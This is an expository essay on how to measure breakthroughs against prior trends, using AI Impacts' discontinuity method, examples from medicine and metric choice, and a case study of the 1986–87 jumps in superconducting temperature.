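# Breakthroughs in materials science and medicine measured against prior trends

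## What it means to measure a breakthrough against its trend

A breakthrough is an advance that looks much larger than the ones around it. Penicillin, high-temperature superconductors and the early vaccines all have that reputation. Reputation is a poor guide to size because most fields were already improving before their famous discovery, and some of the later gains would have arrived without it. One way to size a breakthrough is to compare it with the earlier pace of progress. If a field had been gaining two units a year and a discovery added sixty units at once, the discovery was worth about thirty years of ordinary progress. A discontinuity is a sudden advance far ahead of the earlier path, measured by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier pace.

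The comparison starts with a metric, the quantity used to track progress, such as a temperature, a cure rate or deaths per 100,000 people. The choice of metric can change how far ahead of trend a breakthrough appears. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for evidence on how AI may develop, lists eight possible metrics for the cotton gin, the machine that pulls seeds out of cotton, in its guide *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They include the cotton a gin can clean per minute in a laboratory, the cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of the work and the number of injuries. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which collects its results, the group put Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 some 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in pounds of cotton per person per day. It tentatively doubted that there had been a large jump in progress when measured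 by the cost of ginning.

For many technologies, the natural data are a record series, a dated list of the best values anyone has achieved. The prior trend is the path of the records set before the advance, extended forward.

### The calculation

AI Impacts computes the size of a discontinuity as follows:

discontinuity = (new value − previous record) ÷ past yearly rate − years since the previous record

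In the group's example, the previous record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the past rate of progress was two units a year. A new development reaches 800 units. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at that rate. Five of those years had already passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Subtracting the elapsed time avoids counting late progress as fast progress. Suppose the same step from 600 to 800 had come after a hundred years without any new record. At the old rate, 200 units is a hundred years' progress, so subtracting the hundred years elapsed gives a discontinuity of 100 − 100 = 0. People at the time would still have seen a sudden leap, and after ninety-nine flat years they would have had good reason not to expect it. The measure reflects a choice to count only how far a discovery moves a field ahead of its old trend, and not the progress that brings it back to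 that trend.

### Which trend to extend

Every term in the formula except the past rate can be looked up in records. To calculate the past rate, we have to decide what shape the trend has. A linear trend adds the same amount each year, while an exponential trend grows by the same percentage. The calculation for an exponential trend is the same but uses logarithms of the values, so that each doubling counts equally.

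Suppose the record in the example had stood at 500 units fifty years before it reached 600. If the trend is linear, the record rose two units a year, and the discontinuity at the jump to 800 is again 95 years. If the trend is exponential, the record grew about 0.37 percent a year and would take about 79 years to climb from 600 to 800, so the discontinuity shrinks to about 74 years.

Real cases can move much further. Nuño Sempere investigated the subject independently in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, measuring records for travelling around the world in both time and the logarithm of time.

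| Advance | Years ahead, plain time | Years ahead, logarithm of time |
|---|---|---|
| Later voyages after the first two explorers (1586) | 203 | 240 |
| Liners and trains (1870) | 740 | 1,986 |
| Aircraft (1931) | 11 | 40.5 |
| Yuri Gagarin's orbit (1961) | 1 | 27.5 |

Gagarin's flight cut the record travel time by 31 hours, when records had been falling by about six hours a year. On a linear trend, that is five years of progress made in roughly four, so the flight came about a year early. On a logarithmic trend, it came more than 25 years early, because it was some eighteen times faster than the previous record and record times had been halving only every seven or eight years. The logarithmic trend is the better choice here because, as Sempere points out, a straight line through falling travel times eventually predicts negative ones.

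AI Impacts expects trends to be linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else. It tends to treat a trend that does not curve upward as linear, and leans toward exponential where the shape is ambiguous. This can exaggerate how far ahead of its trend a breakthrough was. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace, one of the project's primary authors, gives the example of the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. The ship was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships. However, warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens toward infinity at a fixed date, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

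The best evidence for exponential trends as a default concerns costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost histories for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically clear, from transistors to polystyrene to milk. They then made forecasts from successive past dates, assuming that the logarithm of cost changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as this model implied. Costs sometimes departed from their trends, but not often or far enough to make forecasting useless. These results do not show that a superconducting temperature or a cure rate should grow exponentially, and a cure rate cannot do so for long because it cannot exceed 100 percent.

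AI Impacts calculates a trend's yearly rate by taking the first and last points of the chosen period and dividing the difference by the years between them, rather than fitting a line through all the points. Farmer and Lafond's work helps to justify this method. They estimate their yearly rate the same way, because the average of the yearly changes depends only on the first and last values. That average is the sum (second − first) + (third − second) + ... + (last − next to last), divided by the number of years. Every value in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. If shocks are lasting, as they are in this model, the forecast should also start from the latest value rather than from a fitted line, and AI Impacts' formula does start there. However, one odd value at either end can shift the whole rate, so the choice of starting date matters a lot.

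The choice of baseline is a judgement, and researchers may revise it at each new point. When a faster mode of growth seems to have begun, AI Impacts generally starts a new trend at the third point, so it takes two jumps in a row to change what the group expects next. A burst of rapid progress can therefore register as two discontinuities before the baseline changes.

### Thresholds, and how much surprise a jump deserves

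AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and large if it is at least a hundred. Both thresholds are round numbers with no statistical meaning. A ten-year jump is remarkable if the earlier trend was smooth and well documented, but it may mean little if the trend was drawn through four scattered points.

For this reason Grace also judged whether each discontinuity was a clear departure from an established trend. If it was, the group calls it robust. In the data on book production, several points are a hundred years ahead of the best-guess curve, including one after the printing press. They did not qualify as robust, because the data are somewhat noisy and come at intervals of fifty or a hundred years, so a lead of that size is not very surprising.

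The judgement was informal, but a formula from Farmer and Lafond shows what it depends on. In their basic model, the expected squared error of a forecast is proportional to t + t²/m, where t is the number of years forecast and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. In their data, a technology whose cost fell by about 10 percent a year had yearly shocks roughly as big as one year's progress. If such a technology has twenty years of history and a new value comes five years after the last, the typical error is the square root of 5 + 25/20, or 2.5 years of progress. A ten-year discontinuity is four times that. With five years of history and a gap of twenty, the typical error is the square root of 20 + 400/5, or ten years of progress, so chance would often produce a discontinuity of the same size. Real errors were larger than the basic model predicts, because shocks in neighbouring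 years tended to go in the same direction.

### A jump or a faster pace

A discontinuity is a single jump in the level of a metric, while a change in rate is a lasting shift in how fast the metric improves, which can matter far more over time. Air speed records had both at once. According to AI Impacts, the 1956 flight of the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, was 19 years ahead of trend, and the average yearly gain rose from 16 miles per hour before the flight to 129 after it. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon afterwards, and Grace considers this faster growth the clearer effect of the press.

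Discontinuities and changes in the rate of progress often occur together. Grace counted relatively sharp changes of rate in 15 of the 38 trends the group studied, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the overlap may result from the way discontinuities are calculated. Suppose a metric that had gained two units a year starts gaining twenty a year immediately after one record, and the next record comes five years later. The new record will be 100 units higher, a gain that would have taken 50 years at the old rate. The formula subtracts the 5 years that passed and gives a discontinuity of 45 years, even though the metric rose steadily between the two records. When data points are far apart, it can be impossible to distinguish a change of rate from a sudden jump until several more points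 are available.

### What the investigation was for

AI Impacts did this work to inform expectations about AI, particularly whether progress toward human-level systems is likely to include an abrupt jump, using the frequency of jumps in other technologies as a starting estimate. The group collected about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities and investigated 38 trends, choosing ones that looked likely to contain jumps, so its counts give at most a loose upper bound for technology in general. It found 88 substantial discontinuities across twenty of the trends. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor found in 1987.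 The superconductor is the only material on the list, and there are no medicines. The group did test penicillin against American syphilis deaths, but found no jump of even ten years. Grace thought much of the data somewhat unreliable, but would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events.

### Records and outcomes

The calculation suits record series best. A record is replaced only by a better value, so the series never gets worse, and it keeps improving even when the underlying process does not. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, gives the standard result that, for independent draws from an unchanging distribution, the chance that the next draw is a record after n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1). The hundredth draw therefore has a one in a hundred chance, and a hundred draws yield about five records on average, counting the first. If chemists tested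 compounds at random, the best value would keep rising slowly with no gain in understanding, and it would rise faster if they tested more compounds each year. When the number of attempts per year is constant, the spacing between records can help distinguish luck from real improvement. Under pure luck, records become ever rarer, whereas if the average rises steadily, the chance of a new record settles, under mild conditions, at a constant level.

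Data on deaths, infections and hospital admissions can rise as well as fall, and they reflect all the causes at work in a whole population rather than the best that anyone could do. The formula can go badly wrong with such data. For example, a death rate that has been falling by 2 per 100,000 a year might stand at 60, rise to 80 the next year because of an epidemic, and return to its old path at 56 the year after. Measured from the epidemic year, the drop is 24, or twelve years of progress in one. The end of the epidemic would therefore register as an eleven-year discontinuity, enough to count as substantial, even though the death rate had only returned to its earlier trend.

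Epidemiologists' version of this comparison is the interrupted time series. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, illustrate it with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The counterfactual is the earlier trend, continued as if there had been no ban. A regression can estimate changes in level and slope separately, using every observation rather than just two. They advise researchers to decide which kind of change to expect before looking at the outcome data, because choosing afterwards makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect. For the ban, they assumed only a change in level and estimated an 11 percent fall in admissions for acute coronary events such as heart attacks.

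Even a clear break does not identify its cause. The analysis could adjust for the seasonal pattern in admissions, but Italian hospitals had also been introducing a new blood test since 2000, and a change in diagnosis can alter the number of coronary events recorded even if the number that occur stays the same. The method also works best when the outcome responds quickly or after a well-defined delay, so Lopez Bernal and colleagues consider lung cancer a less suitable measure of a smoking ban. When an intervention spreads gradually, they model its effect as a change in slope. A drug that reached patients over a decade could change the slope of the death rate, even if its discovery was sudden.

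## Choosing what to measure when the advance is a discovery

Engineering problems usually come with a metric. Shipping lines wanted faster crossings and bridge builders wanted longer spans, and both could compare each new record with the last. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) describes magnetic storage as an industry of this kind. For thirty years its firms competed to raise areal density, the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk. Such competition produces the long series of closely spaced records needed to calculate a discontinuity.

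Sood and colleagues modelled 25 technologies in six markets as sequences of steps separated by waits. Technologies that had already taken many steps tended to take smaller ones at shorter intervals, while those with long average waits went on taking large steps. To explain this, they propose that firms without a shared goal scatter their efforts over many measures, so progress on any one measure comes rarely. If they are right, a large jump on one measure may partly mean that few people had been working on it.

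A discovery may have no earlier data series, as when physicists found in 1911 that mercury loses its electrical resistance at 4.2 kelvin. AI Impacts scores an advance only if it has at least two earlier data points, so the discovery of superconductivity has no score, while a better superconductor found in 1987 counts as 140 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an essay on whether human-level AI will arrive abruptly, excludes such beginnings. Any metric that starts at zero shows infinitely many years of progress on its first day, even if it tracks something as minor as a new brand of scooter.

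The essay also argues that an important new ability should improve some broader metric that people already cared about. This suggests a partial remedy: looking for an older way of meeting the same need. Aeroplanes began a new series for powered flight, but they joined an existing series for the speed of crossing the Atlantic, which sailing ships had started. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was 351 years ahead of the previous trend in crossing speed.

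Thresholds cause a different problem. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. By Grace's rough calculation, a missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The previous speed record for carrying a weapon across was 288 knots. Rockets could therefore have improved smoothly for decades without appearing in the record of transatlantic speeds, then entered it far above all earlier entries. Grace points out that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

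Some advances improve something that nobody had been measuring. Makers of cathode-ray monitors competed mainly on resolution until liquid-crystal screens offered compactness. Sood and colleagues expect progress on the old dimension to slow in such cases, as established firms try to compete on the new one. An analyst who had only the resolution series might therefore see the breakthrough as a slowdown. Other technologies are difficult to rank in absolute terms, and Sempere's notes in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories* give cryptography as an example.

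### A physical property or a use

A physical property, such as a temperature or an energy density, is easiest to compare across decades because laboratories can measure it in the same units whatever the state of the market. But a huge gain in a property may bring little practical benefit. For example, AI Impacts estimates that the first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive. It found no clear improvement in their cost-effectiveness, though it considers that evidence weak.

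The group's essay on AI offers a reason to expect this pattern. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres per second is a hundred times as useful as one that fires just below that speed. Gunmakers who know this will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach it. When one of them succeeds, the speed of guns jumps, but so does the price, and buyers' value for money hardly changes.

This argument depends on people foreseeing the gains. It fits a planned weapons programme better than an accidental discovery, because people cannot spend gains in advance if they do not expect them. An unforeseen drug could therefore bring a jump in value as well as performance.

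Measuring a use comes closer to what people want, but the analyst has to specify which use. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of trend for sending a 140-character message, but it took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message. At that rate, anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. A use can also come long after the discovery, because it may need cheap manufacturing or trained staff first.

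### Ideal conditions or ordinary practice

Medical researchers distinguish a treatment's efficacy, which is how well it works in trials, from its effectiveness, which is how well it works in ordinary care. Measuring efficacy separates the discovery's contribution from the effects of shortages, missed doses and poor diagnosis. But it can understate the benefit of a new treatment whose main advantage is that people can tolerate it.

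Suppose an old treatment cures 90 percent of patients who finish it, but only half finish. A new one cures 92 percent of those who finish, and nine in ten do. The cure rate rises by only two percentage points among patients who finish, but it rises from 45 to about 83 percent among all who start, if those who drop out are not cured. Grace tentatively reads the syphilis literature in a similar way, noting that penicillin seemed little more effective than its predecessor when patients took it, but was much less unpleasant to take.

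Results in practice have the opposite weakness of improving for reasons unrelated to the discovery. Better nursing or earlier diagnosis will raise the cure rate of an unchanged drug. Records of practice are also often secondhand. AI Impacts notes that even "cotton ginned per day by users" is incomplete as a metric until analysts specify how they will get the figure, for example from a claim in a source that a researcher can find within a day.

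### Benefit alone or net of cost and harm

Counting only a discovery's benefit is practical because the data usually exist, but it risks crediting the discovery with gains that its side effects cancel. A drug might cut deaths from an infection from 40 to 10 per hundred patients but kill five others through side effects, so deaths from all causes would fall only to 15. Counting deaths from all causes puts benefit and harm on one scale, so no one has to weigh them against each other.

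Including money in the metric is harder. The price of a patented drug may be far above what it costs to make, so the net gain to buyers can look small at launch and then jump when the patent expires, years after the discovery. Pain and lost working time rarely have a price. Grace wanted to measure penicillin's effect on the full burden of treating syphilis but found no ready figures and settled for a rough qualitative picture, which showed no clear discontinuity because treatment was already improving fast. Broader metrics tend to have poorer data, which makes a jump easier to miss.

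None of these metrics includes the effort that went into the discovery. Economists who study research productivity divide progress by that effort. Productivity can fall even while a record rises at a steady pace, if the number of researchers keeps growing. This ratio measures how hard progress has become, which is separate from how suddenly any one advance arrived.

### One product or a whole population

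A hypothetical example shows how much a drug's slow spread can hide a sudden discovery. A disease's case fatality, the share of patients who die of it, falls from 60 to 40 percent over 40 years, or half a percentage point a year. A new drug then cuts fatality to 10 percent among those who receive it. That 30-point drop equals 60 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the drug arrives immediately after the last measurement, there is no elapsed time to subtract from the 60 years.

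Now suppose that the drug reaches another 10 percent of patients each year, and that everyone else still faces the old 40 percent risk. Average fatality falls by three points in the first year, to 37 percent. That drop would have taken six years on the old trend, so it puts fatality five years ahead. Each later year adds another five years to the lead, so no single year reaches the ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity. After ten years, every patient gets the drug and fatality is 10 percent, 50 years ahead of the old trend.

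An analyst with annual figures would see a sixfold change in rate, while one with figures for every tenth year would see a 50-year discontinuity in the same epidemic. Population data show how many people benefited and when, but they combine the size of the discovery with the speed of its adoption. Deaths per 100,000 people also depend on how many people catch the disease.

### A linear or a logarithmic scale

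Data on performance as well as cost give some support for using logarithms. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) cites work by Magee and colleagues that found a strong exponential pattern in 28 fields of technology. Sood and colleagues, however, found that Moore's law, which predicts regular doublings in the performance of computer chips, did not hold in their data across markets or even for every technology within one market. They also warn that a "law" with no fixed slope is easy to fit in hindsight. The name "Moore's law" has been used both for doubling every year, which gives a thousandfold gain in a decade, and for doubling every 18 months, which gives a hundredfold gain.

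With percentages, the analyst must also decide which quantity to take the logarithm of, such as fatality or survival. In the invented disease, fatality fell from 60 to 40 percent over the first 40 years, and the drug then cut it to 10 percent. At the earlier proportional rate, the fall from 40 to 10 percent would have taken about 137 years. Measured as survival, the same history runs from 40 to 60 percent, and then to 90 percent with the drug. Both steps multiply survival by 1.5, so by this measure the drug's effect equals only 40 years of progress at the earlier rate.

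A compromise is to use the odds of death, which are deaths divided by survivors. The logarithm of the odds gives the same answer, here about 88 years, whether the analyst counts deaths or survivors.

| How the analyst measures the drug | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| Treated patients, percentage points | 60 |
| Treated patients, logarithm of fatality | 137 |
| Treated patients, logarithm of survival | 40 |
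| Treated patients, logarithm of the odds of death | 88 |
| All patients, percentage points, first year of use | 5 |
| All patients, percentage points, first ten years of use | 50 |

Percentage points are the natural choice for counting lives, since the drug saves 30 more patients in every hundred. The logarithm of fatality is suitable when doctors have been removing a steady share of the remaining risk. Two readings, 60 and 40 percent, are too few to show which pattern the disease was following.

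Logarithms can also put the jump in the wrong year. As the drug spreads, fatality in the whole population falls by three percentage points every year, but the proportional fall grows as the total shrinks. The first year of use therefore gains about seven years on the original logarithmic trend, while the tenth, when fatality drops from 13 to 10 percent, gains about 25, although no more patients gained access in that year than in any other.

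### AI Impacts' counts by type of metric

AI Impacts sorted its 38 metrics in two ways. One sorting concerns what the metric describes:

- technical metrics describe basic physical quantities, such as particle energy
- product metrics describe usable goods or services, such as the size of ships
- industry metrics describe a whole industry, such as total book production
- societal metrics describe society at large, such as deaths from syphilis

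Metrics also differ in how close they come to the purpose of the work. A feature, such as a ship's size, is desirable but falls well short of the whole purpose. A performance proxy, such as a treatment's effectiveness, roughly captures the purpose. A value proxy approximates overall worth, including costs.

| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities of ten years or more | Average per trend | Trends with at least one |
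|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 13 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| All other types | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |

Product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, while the other 22 metrics together averaged 0.7. This is only weak evidence that basic science is less prone to sudden jumps than the making of large objects, partly because the trends overlap. Four of them track the height of structures in slightly different ways, and the Empire State Building produces a discontinuity in all four.

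Trends also cover very different lengths of time. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest battleships had eleven discontinuities between 1637 and 1876, about one every 22 years. The highest superconducting temperature had four between 1911 and 1993, about one every 20 years. The battleship trend had nearly three times as many discontinuities, but at almost the same rate per year.

Counting only whether a trend had any discontinuity avoids some of this distortion. Thirteen of the 16 product features had one, compared with four of the eight technical features. If both types were equally prone to jumps and the trends were independent, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in six. The trends overlap, so the evidence for a real difference is even weaker.

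The categories do not separate discoveries from engineering either. Particle energy is a technical metric, but it rises when engineers build better accelerators, and none of the three accelerator trends had a discontinuity. Superconducting temperature accounted for four of the eight discontinuities in its category. Grace noticed that nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor both followed major advances in basic science, and wondered whether such advances are especially likely to cause discontinuities. From a list of discoveries, she guessed that the twentieth century saw about 70 advances of similar importance. Two discontinuities from 70 advances would be unremarkable, but probably far fewer than 70 brought an immediate new capability, and she left the question open.

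She attributes the high count for product features partly to selection. Sizes and speeds are easy to measure, so researchers are more likely both to choose them and to find jumps in them. There were only three value proxies, all hard to measure, and none showed a discontinuity.

Sempere tried to reduce the selection problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and, mostly after reading their entries, judged that 12 had undergone a big discontinuity. Because he did not require numerical data, he could include advances on measures that nobody had recorded. But he had to rely more on his own judgement, and he suspected that his interest in the subject might lead him to see too many jumps. A member of AI Impacts commented that the group had investigated eight of the same technologies and found discontinuities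 in three, while Sempere had listed nearly all eight as plausibly big discontinuities.

### Choosing a metric after seeing the jump

An analyst who is free to choose any metric can find one that makes almost any event discontinuous. AI Impacts gives the example of seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household found a shop that sold it cheaply. Needlessly specific metrics also tend to show more jumps. The group expects miles travelled per dollar to be jumpier for one brand of scooter than for scooters in general, and jumpier for scooters than for all transport. It excludes both kinds of metric, along with quantities that nobody was trying to improve.

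Even sensible metrics can mislead if an analyst tries several and reports only the most impressive result. Suppose each metric has a 10 percent chance of showing a ten-year jump through noise alone. The chance that at least one of eight independent metrics shows one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 percent. Real metrics for one technology tend to move together, which lowers the figure, but freedom to choose the scale and starting date raises it.

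The bias can also favor continuity. One commenter on Sempere's essay complained that a determined researcher can make any upheaval look continuous with enough archival work and variables. For example, the number of coronavirus cases follows a smooth curve, but the pandemic still surprised most governments. Sempere replied that he had not searched for continuity in this way and had found a dozen big discontinuities.

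The usual defence is to choose the metrics before looking at the numbers and then report all of them, as clinical researchers do when they register a trial's main outcome in advance. A historian already knows that penicillin is famous, but can still fix the metric, the scale and the starting date before assembling the data. The best metrics are based on goals that people in the field stated before the discovery, because its success could not have influenced those goals.

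AI Impacts followed part of this practice. It published its results for penicillin on four syphilis metrics, although none showed a large jump. But it chose metrics partly by how easily it could find data, and it set some aside unfinished.

If analysts could use only metrics chosen in advance, those who had chosen screen resolution would have missed what was new about liquid-crystal monitors. Analysts can add a metric that became important only after the discovery, as long as they label it as such and report the results on the older metrics beside it.

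## The 1986 and 1987 jumps in superconducting temperature

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, so a current started in a closed ring can circulate indefinitely with no power supply. Every known superconductor does this only below a critical temperature, Tc. Physicists give Tc in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius but start from absolute zero, −273°C. The highest known Tc is a fairly good measure of a discovery, because physicists had been trying to raise it for decades before the advances of 1986 and 1987, and any well-equipped laboratory can check a claim.

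The series of record temperatures began in 1911 in Leiden, where Heike Kamerlingh Onnes had learned to liquefy helium. His group tested mercury because repeated distillation made it very pure, and found that its resistance vanished at 4.2 K. In his centenary history, *Down the path of least resistance*, the physicist Paul Grant points out that a piece of lead lying around the laboratory would have been far easier to use. Lead superconducts at 7.2 K, so even the first record depended on which metal the group chose to cool.

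| Year | Material | Critical temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K |
| 1930 | Niobium | 9.3 K |
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 K |
| 1952 | Vanadium-silicon | 17 K |
| 1954 | Niobium-tin | 18 K |
| 1973 | Niobium-germanium | 23.2 K |
| 1986 | Lanthanum-barium copper oxide | 35 K |
| 1987 | Yttrium-barium copper oxide | 93 K |
| 1988 | Bismuth, then thallium copper oxides | 105 K, then about 125 K |
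| 1993 | Mercury-barium-calcium copper oxide | about 133 K |

Progress was slowing before 1986. The record superconducting temperature rose by about 12 K in the thirty years to 1941, by about 7 K in the next thirty-two, and not at all in the thirteen after that. From 1952, the best materials all had the A15 crystal structure. Alex Braginsky of Westinghouse, whose laboratory set the 1973 record, told Physics Today that a few years after that record he and his colleagues were "quite sure" A15 materials could not reach much higher temperatures (*Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen*, 1987).

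### The ceiling near 30 K

Many physicists thought that theory ruled out much higher temperatures in any material. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer had explained superconductivity in 1957, in what physicists call BCS theory. An electron moving through a crystal pulls the positively charged atoms slightly towards it, and the distortion attracts a second electron. The electrons form pairs, and the pairs move together without scattering. In its simplest form, the theory gives

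Tc ≈ Θ × e^(−1/λ)

where Θ measures how fast the atoms vibrate, expressed as a temperature, and λ measures how strongly the vibrations act on the electrons.

The 30 K limit came from later arguments that Θ and λ could not both be large, not from the formula itself. Anderson, who had published one such argument with Marvin Cohen in 1972, told *Physics Today* that raising the frequency of the vibrations weakens the attraction between electrons, which varies inversely with the square of that frequency. He also thought that very strong coupling would make the electrons so heavy that they would stop moving freely. William McMillan had reached a maximum of 30 to 40 K by a different argument in 1968. With values typical of the A15 compounds, the limit is about 25 K, very close to the record of the time, according to *Understanding Novel Superconductors with Ab Initio Calculations* (2019).

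These were limits on particular kinds of material. Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025), in *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure*, note that McMillan's maximum holds only within a given class of materials, and that the fuller version of the theory has no maximum. In the formula they take from McMillan, with λ = 2 and a standard allowance for the repulsion between electrons, Tc is about 14 percent of the average vibration frequency. A metal whose average is 200 K would superconduct below about 29 K, and one whose average is 1,800 K, near the top of the range they calculated for some 20,000 metals, would superconduct below 260 K. They doubt that any real material combines such fast vibrations with such strong coupling at ordinary pressure. Their best candidates have a Tc of roughly 80 to 115 K, which puts the practical limit at three or four times the old one.

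Cohen and Anderson did not rule out exceptions, according to the theoretical paper *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons*, and Cohen later accepted the main counterarguments, according to *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors* (2025). Their readers still believed in a ceiling. Sadovskii (2021), in *Limits of Eliashberg Theory and Bounds for Superconducting Transition Temperature*, describes 30 to 40 K as the traditional limit, and Physics World's *Temperatures rising* gives around 30 K as the common interpretation of BCS theory. High-pressure hydrogen compounds have since passed 200 K by the ordinary electron-phonon mechanism.

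### From nickel to copper

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller worked at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, which had studied insulating oxides for more than twenty years. In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides* (1987), they recall that Müller first took the idea of superconductivity near 100 K seriously because of calculations on metallic hydrogen published in 1971. They worked within the theory that vibrations pair electrons, and wanted a material where those vibrations would act unusually strongly.

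Two oxides had already been found to superconduct at about 13 K, one of lithium and titanium in 1973 and another of barium, lead and bismuth in 1975. This was well below the record but surprisingly high for materials with so few mobile electrons. Bednorz and Müller looked for oxides containing metal ions that distort the cage of oxygen atoms around them, hoping that each electron would drag such a distortion along as it moved. They started with lanthanum-nickel oxides in the late summer of 1983 and found no superconductivity in more than two years of work.

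In late 1985 Bednorz read an article by the French chemists Claude Michel, Larbi Er-Rakho and Bernard Raveau about a barium-lanthanum-copper oxide that conducted like a metal and interested them as a catalyst. Bednorz made a series of samples in a day but put off measuring them because of a visit by IBM's research director and a long holiday. In January 1986 he saw the resistance of one sample fall by half at 11 K. Within two weeks, he and Müller had raised the temperature at which the drop began to 35 K by changing the composition and the heat treatment.

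Physics Today credited the discovery to careful planning, while Grant calls it serendipitous. The pair certainly planned their choice of oxides, but the compound they set out to make did not superconduct. They succeeded because their wet-chemical method produced a mixture containing a different compound that did.

Researchers had often been unable to reproduce earlier reports of high-temperature superconductivity, and a falling resistance can have other causes. Bednorz and Müller therefore began the title of their first paper, submitted in April 1986, with the word "Possible". A better test is whether the material expels a magnetic field, as superconductors do. Their instrument for measuring this was not ready until September, but it then confirmed the result. Most specialists paid attention only after a group at the University of Tokyo had repeated the work by late November.

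### From 35 to 93 K in a year

Before the end of 1986, laboratories in Tokyo, New Jersey and Beijing had replaced barium with strontium and reached about 40 K. Paul Chu's group in Houston put the original material under pressure and saw superconductivity begin at 52 K. Since pressure helped, it made sense to try shrinking the crystal by replacing lanthanum with yttrium, a smaller atom.

Wu, Ashburn and colleagues (1987), in *Superconductivity at 93 K*, reported a stable, reproducible transition between 80 and 93 K at ordinary pressure. The team, from the universities of Alabama and Houston, announced the result to the press on 16 February but, on a patent attorney's advice, kept the composition secret until publication on 2 March. Their sample was a green mixture, and within days several laboratories found that its superconducting part was black. By mid-March chemists had substituted eleven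 other elements for yttrium and still obtained superconductivity above 90 K.

Michel and Raveau had missed this discovery too. According to Grant, they had made copper oxides of the same type four years before Chu, but their laboratory had no equipment to cool them far enough.

Experiments soon showed that current in the copper oxides moves in units of two electron charges, as in older superconductors, which supported the idea that the electrons pair. But the copper oxides cast doubt on whether ordinary vibrations could supply the attraction between electrons, and by April 1987 theorists had proposed several quite different alternatives.

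Adding calcium and changing the other metals raised the record further. Bismuth compounds reached 105 K, thallium compounds about 125 K, and in 1993 Andreas Schilling and colleagues in Zurich reported a mercury compound that superconducted above 130 K.

### How far ahead of the trend

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) treats the record up to 1986 as a straight line and recalculates its slope at each new point. Between 1911 and 1973, the record rose by 19 K, or about 0.31 K a year. The 1986 discovery added 11.8 K, which would have taken about 39 years at that rate. It came 13 years after the previous record, so the discontinuity is 26 years.

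For 1987 the slope has to include the new point at 35 K, which raises it to 30.8 K in 75 years, or 0.41 K a year. The calculation is then

(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

AI Impacts also lists a 14-year discontinuity for niobium nitride in 1941 and a ten-year one for the bismuth compound. Neither means much, the first because the trend before 1941 rests on very few points. By the time of the bismuth compound, the average slope had jumped to about 1.17 K a year, so its 12 K gain equaled 10.3 years of progress. AI Impacts dates the compound to 1987, the same year as the yttrium compound. Using the more usual date of 1988 would shorten the discontinuity by a year, putting it below the ten-year threshold.

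The table below repeats the calculation for the copper oxides under other reasonable assumptions. The figures of 26 and 140 are the group's, and the rest come from the same formula, using whole years.

| Comparison | Years ahead, linear trend | Years ahead, logarithmic trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 alone, 23.2 to 35 K | 26 | 2 |
| 1987 alone, 35 to 93 K | 140 | 34 |
| 1987 alone, starting from the strontium record of 40 K | 110 | 27 |
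| The same, but counting the yttrium compound as 80 K | 83 | 22 |
| Both discoveries together, 23.2 K in 1973 to 93 K in 1987 | 214 | 36 |
| Both together, with the trend starting in 1941 | 296 | 106 |

How far ahead of the trend the two jumps appear depends most on the choice of scale. On a logarithmic scale, the record grew by about 2.8 percent a year between 1911 and 1986. At that pace, the 2.7-fold rise from 35 to 93 K would take about 35 years. It took one, so the 1987 discovery came about 34 years early. By the same measure, the 1986 discovery at 35 K was only two years early, because the record had not risen in the previous thirteen years.

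A straight line fits the earlier history better, though. Growth averaged 4.5 percent a year up to 1941 and 1.2 percent from then until 1973, so an exponential curve through the whole period greatly overstates the rate of progress by the 1970s. If the logarithmic trend starts in 1941, the two discoveries together were 106 years ahead of it, although its slope then depends on just two endpoints.

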